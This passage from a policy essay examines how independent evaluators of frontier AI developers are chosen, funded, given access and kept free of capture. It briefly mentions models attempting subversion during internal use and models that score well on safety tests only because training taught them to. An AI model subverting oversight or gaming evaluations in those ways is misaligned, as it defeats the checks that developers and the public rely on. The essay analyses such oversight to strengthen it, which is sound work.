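| Different viewpoints | Several organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements | The choice of which organisations |
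| Transparency | Publication of methods, findings, access and terms; unfiltered contact with the board | Time-limited redactions to protect critical trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety |
| No retaliation | Protection from lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | No express duty to invite the same evaluator again |
| Access | The systems, data, tools and offices that senior internal risk assessors use, and private conversations with staff | Sensitive data about customers and other outsiders |

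The letter's conditions are stricter about evaluators' access than about how evaluators are selected. A company could meet them while choosing and paying its own evaluators, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. The letter also does not specify who decides whether a trade secret is "critical".

The agreements that followed meet some of the conditions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, which comes close to meeting the access condition. But Anthropic's redaction rights over METR's October assessment went well beyond what the letter allows. OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different specialities, but it limits whom Apollo's team may speak to, which falls short of the condition that evaluators can talk privately with relevant staff.

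Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds a method in which evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Mowshowitz reports that one of OpenAI's four claims is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Both sides can check a precise claim, and the developer can't easily reinterpret it afterwards. But whoever words the claim also decides what it covers. OpenAI's claim doesn't cover attempts during training, and a company that wrote all its own claims could omit its weakest point from every one. Evaluators should therefore be able to add claims.

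### Letting developers pay without letting them choose

Evaluators who refuse fees still need money and computing power. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and accepts no cash from leading AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. METR also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free computing power, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

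Donations may not cover yearly audits of every large developer. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested pooled funding from the industry and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Suppose six developers pay equal amounts into a pool, and an independent panel assigns the auditors. If one developer leaves because it dislikes a report, and the cut is spread evenly, the auditor who wrote the report loses a sixth of its income from the pool. Under an ordinary contract, it would lose the client's whole fee. If the law made the payments compulsory, the auditor would lose nothing.

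A pool protects an auditor from one angry client, but all six developers may prefer lenient audits and could jointly press the panel, so they should not appoint it. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Both bodies would cost money to run and would need staff who understand AI but don't depend on the companies. Developers would still control access to the models unless the law also set minimum terms for access.

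### Secrets, security and cost

Developers' first objection is usually that evaluators could leak trade secrets. METR tries to prevent this by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and telling only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). Apollo has suggested that evaluators could read a model's raw reasoning on developer-controlled machines that limit how fast data can leave.

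These precautions deal with leaks, but they don't settle what the evaluator may publish. When a developer wants to remove important evidence from the published report, a second evaluator with the same clearance could read it and state publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. This would reveal no more of the secret, and readers would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation.

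Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) reports two security incidents. In the more worrying one, attackers probed its public systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, but METR calls both incidents near misses and has increased its spending on security. Each evaluator that keeps copies of sensitive files gives attackers another target. It is safer to leave the files with the developer and have the evaluator examine them there with its own viewer and sampling program. But the developer could then record which files the evaluator opens and guess what it suspects, so the agreement should forbid staff who answer the evaluator's questions from seeing that record.

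Paying for all of this would be hard to justify in every evaluation. A small team comparing two chatbots for a school can write its own questions, randomise the order and publish its plan for little more than the cost of staff time. Enclaves make sense when leaked questions would ruin an expensive test or help an attacker. Placing a team inside a company for months is worth the money when the decision concerns risks that no test of the finished model can reveal.

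### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

An evaluator who spends months inside a company will get to know the staff, and may have known them already. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also said that it worked in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many such ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has at the company.

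Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the Forum's 12 members, many of which he says share funders and staff ties with the industry. In a sequel about AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, he argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could comply with the standard while negotiating a much higher salary at that company. He also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence evaluators.

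Gyges and Bak-Coleman show that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but not that they have been lenient. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice this year, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't tell what it might have written if it had fewer friends at the company. Stricter rules would be worthwhile even if every current evaluator were scrupulous, because their successors may not be.

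Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. Rotating the auditors' on-site staff would also help, though each new team would spend its first weeks learning how the company works.

A second evaluator helps most if it has different funders, methods and personal connections from the first. Two evaluators who each miss a problem 30% of the time will both miss it only 9% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same things, they could both miss it as often as 30% of the time. So hiring two organisations from the same small circle may add less protection than it appears to.

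### The evaluator's own power to frame

An evaluator who controls the environment can steer a judgment in all the ways a developer can. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to a safety test, of which 40 break the rules on a strict reading and 15 on a lenient one. The evaluator could truthfully report that 4% of the answers were unsafe or, using the lenient reading, that more than 98% were safe. It may have an incentive to choose either figure, since an alarming result brings attention and a mild one keeps it on good terms with its host.

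Secrecy stops a developer from preparing for a test, but it also makes the evaluator's mistakes harder to detect. Google could not see AVERI's questions, so it could not point out a badly written one, and the public can't check the grading.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on behavioural tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on personal judgment, and Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that others can argue about it and improve the methods. If she is right, moving all the control from the developer to a trusted evaluator would leave much of the problem unsolved.

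It is better to split control among the evaluator, a second evaluator and the developer. The evaluator can choose the questions while the second evaluator keeps a copy and checks them for errors. The developer can correct facts and ask for redactions, but not edit the conclusions. If the evaluator fixes a plan in advance and publishes the plan's hash, it can't choose between strict and lenient readings after seeing the answers. After the test, the evaluator can release a random tenth of the questions with the model's answers and the grades. It can't reuse those questions, but outsiders get a fair sample to check.

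Repeating the evaluation is another check, especially if a different team words the questions and draws the sample. Comparing the results would then show how much the verdict depends on who designed the test. Using one process for several companies also makes it harder to tailor a test to one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and each provided its most capable internal models. If a second team repeated that exercise, it could check whether METR's own choices had influenced the findings.

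### Who should hold each part

The table below is for audits and other evaluations that the public relies on. A developer collecting labels on its chatbot's tone can reasonably keep more control if it discloses this.

| Part of the setting | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An independent panel assigns the evaluator, which picks its own staff; the developer may object on stated security grounds | An evaluator that the developer can't replace has less reason to please it |
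| Which items | The evaluator, with a copy held by a second evaluator | The developer can't train on the questions, and someone can still find the bad ones |
| Order | A random draw that the evaluator runs on a complete list | Neither side can put the convenient cases first |
| Question | The evaluator, in a plan fixed in advance; the developer may comment on facts | The developer knows its systems best but has a stake in the answer |
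| Scale | A regulator or standards body where one has set thresholds; otherwise the evaluator, in advance | Nobody should move the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Interface | The evaluator's viewer, on the developer's machines if the files are sensitive | The developer's labels don't colour the reading, and the files stay where they are |
| Time | The contract, with a minimum period that grows if the developer delivers records late | Delay should not shorten the examination |
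| Background information | The evaluator decides what to request; the developer supplies it or gives a reason that the evaluator can publish | Only the developer has the records, but readers can judge its refusals |
| Help | The evaluator's own tools, plus private interviews with the developer's staff | Staff can explain the records without choosing which ones count |
| What the judge may report | The evaluator writes the conclusions; the developer may request time-limited redactions, and a cleared outsider settles disputes | Real secrets stay secret, but an unflattering finding doesn't become one |
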